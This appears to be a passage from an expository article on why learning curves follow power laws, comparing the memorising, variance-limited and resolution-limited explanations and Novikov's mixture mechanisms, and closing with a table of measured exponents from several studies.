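Noisy labels do not change the slow rate. They require the learner to estimate the average label in each situation, which adds a term of order 1/N to the squared error. For large N, the error from rare situations is larger than that term whenever β/(1+β) is below 1.

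The main weakness of the explanation is that the learner never generalises from one situation to a similar one. Hutter calls the model totally unrealistic as an account of deep learning, though he thinks it captures a true reason for the power laws. Applying it to a measured exponent would require defining the "situations" and counting them.

### More examples than parameters, or fewer

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) gives a different explanation that starts from model size and distinguishes two regimes for how error depends on N.

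In the variance-limited regime, a model with a fixed number of parameters is trained on far more examples than it has parameters. By a looser version of the maximum-likelihood argument, the gap between the test loss and its limit shrinks as 1/N for any dataset, provided that the loss changes smoothly with the trained weights.

In the resolution-limited regime, the model has far more parameters than examples and fits every training example. Its error then depends on how far a new input is from the nearest training inputs. If the data fill a space of d dimensions, this distance shrinks as N^(−1/d), as it does for the nearest-neighbour method. A network that interpolates between training points in nearly straight pieces makes an error of the order of the distance squared. Squaring that for the loss gives

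excess loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

which has an exponent below 1 once d is above 4. The smoothing rate for noisy data and a function with two derivatives is N^(−4/(4+d)), so noise makes learning slower still. With ten dimensions, the exponents are 0.4 and 0.29.

Here d is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie, which can be much smaller than the number of pixels or columns.

Bahri and colleagues tested both regimes. In the variance-limited regime, they trained networks with about 1,000 parameters on far more than 1,000 examples from standard datasets, averaging over random subsets at each size. The exponents were close to 1 for fully connected and convolutional networks, and for squared error and log loss. This is the clearest case of the 1/N rate for neural networks on real data.

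In the resolution-limited regime, networks that learned from artificial teacher networks had exponents close to 4/d. The relation to d was less clear on standard image datasets. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader groups did not visibly change the exponent, but adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images changed it strongly, so the rate seems to depend more on the inputs than on the labels.

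The split explains several of the earlier numbers. The fixed translation networks of Hestness and colleagues had 17 million and 48 million parameters, and the full training set had about 130 million words or word pieces in each language. That is about 8 and 3 per parameter, whereas the final 1/N regime in the simulations by Müller and colleagues began at about 28 examples per parameter. Hoiem and colleagues trained only the last layer of some networks, but even the smallest such layer for CIFAR-100 has about 51,000 weights, and the largest training set had 40,000 images. That layer's exponent was 0.35 with pre-trained features.

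The exponent of 0.56 for logistic regression on the census records is harder to explain this way, because the dataset has far more rows than the model has weights. Rare categories, such as uncommon occupations, may be responsible, as the rare feature was in the earlier least-squares example.

The two explanations can look alike but give different exponents for the same tail. Bahri and colleagues also studied linear models with very many features, where the data vary much more in some directions than in others. If the variance in direction i is proportional to i^(−(1+β)), the learner can recover roughly the N directions with the most variance from N noise-free examples. The remaining variance and the error both fall as N^(−β). In the memorising model, N examples cover only about N^(1/(1+β)) situations, because most examples repeat a common one. With β = 1, the exponent is 1 for the linear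 model and 1/2 for the memorising one.

### Different causes, the same curve

Novikov also derives power laws from a mixture of learners that each improve exponentially but at different speeds. If the speeds follow a gamma distribution with shape s and scale θ, the average error is

(1 + θN)^(−s)

which is a power law with exponent s for large N. With s = 1/2, it has the same exponent as the memorising model with β = 1.

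When s = 1, the average is 1/(1 + θN), the shifted 1/N form that Cohn and Tesauro fitted to their networks. A mix of many easy and hard subproblems, each with an exponential curve, could therefore produce a shifted 1/N curve on average even if the reasoning behind d/(2N) or V/N does not apply.

Novikov's remaining mechanism concerns training steps rather than examples. Gradient descent reduces the error exponentially in each direction, but faster in some directions than in others. If the speeds follow a power law, the total error can too. When the speed in the i-th direction is proportional to i^(−(1+β)), and each direction's initial contribution to the error is proportional to its speed, the exponent in the number of steps is β/(1+β), the same formula as for rare situations. In large models that see each example only once, steps and examples grow together, so the effects of the two mechanisms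 would overlap on the same plot.

He concludes that it is practically impossible to tell the mechanisms apart using measured curves. That is true of the curve alone, but an experimenter can also change the data, as Bahri and colleagues do in their noise and class-merging experiments. Counting how often situations occur would directly test the memorising model.

### The measurements side by side

In the table, "fitted" means that the floor was a free parameter. All rows describe real data.

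| Study | Data and learner | Model size as N grows | Training sizes | Floor | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortes and colleagues | Handwritten digits, linear classifiers | Fixed | A few hundred to about 15,000 | Cancelled by using the training error | About 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Hestness and colleagues | Translation, 17 and 48 million parameters | Fixed | Up to 4.5 million sentences | Fitted | 0.36 and 0.30 |
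| Hestness and colleagues | Text, speech and images | Grows | Two to three orders of magnitude | None | 0.07 to 0.49 |
| Hoiem and colleagues | Images, mostly pre-trained networks | Fixed | Mostly 25 to 400 per class | Fitted | 0.21 to 0.84, with values of 1 or more excluded |
| Bahri and colleagues | Standard datasets, about 1,000 parameters | Fixed | Far more examples than parameters | Measured from the infinite-data limit | Close to 1 |
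| Ding | Tabular data, random forests | Grows | 2 to about 43,000 rows | Fitted | Median 0.33 |
| Ding | Tabular data, boosted trees | Limited | 2 to about 43,000 rows | Fitted | Median 0.48 |
| Ding | Tabular data, linear classifiers | Fixed | 2 to about 36,000 rows | Fitted | Median 0.83 |
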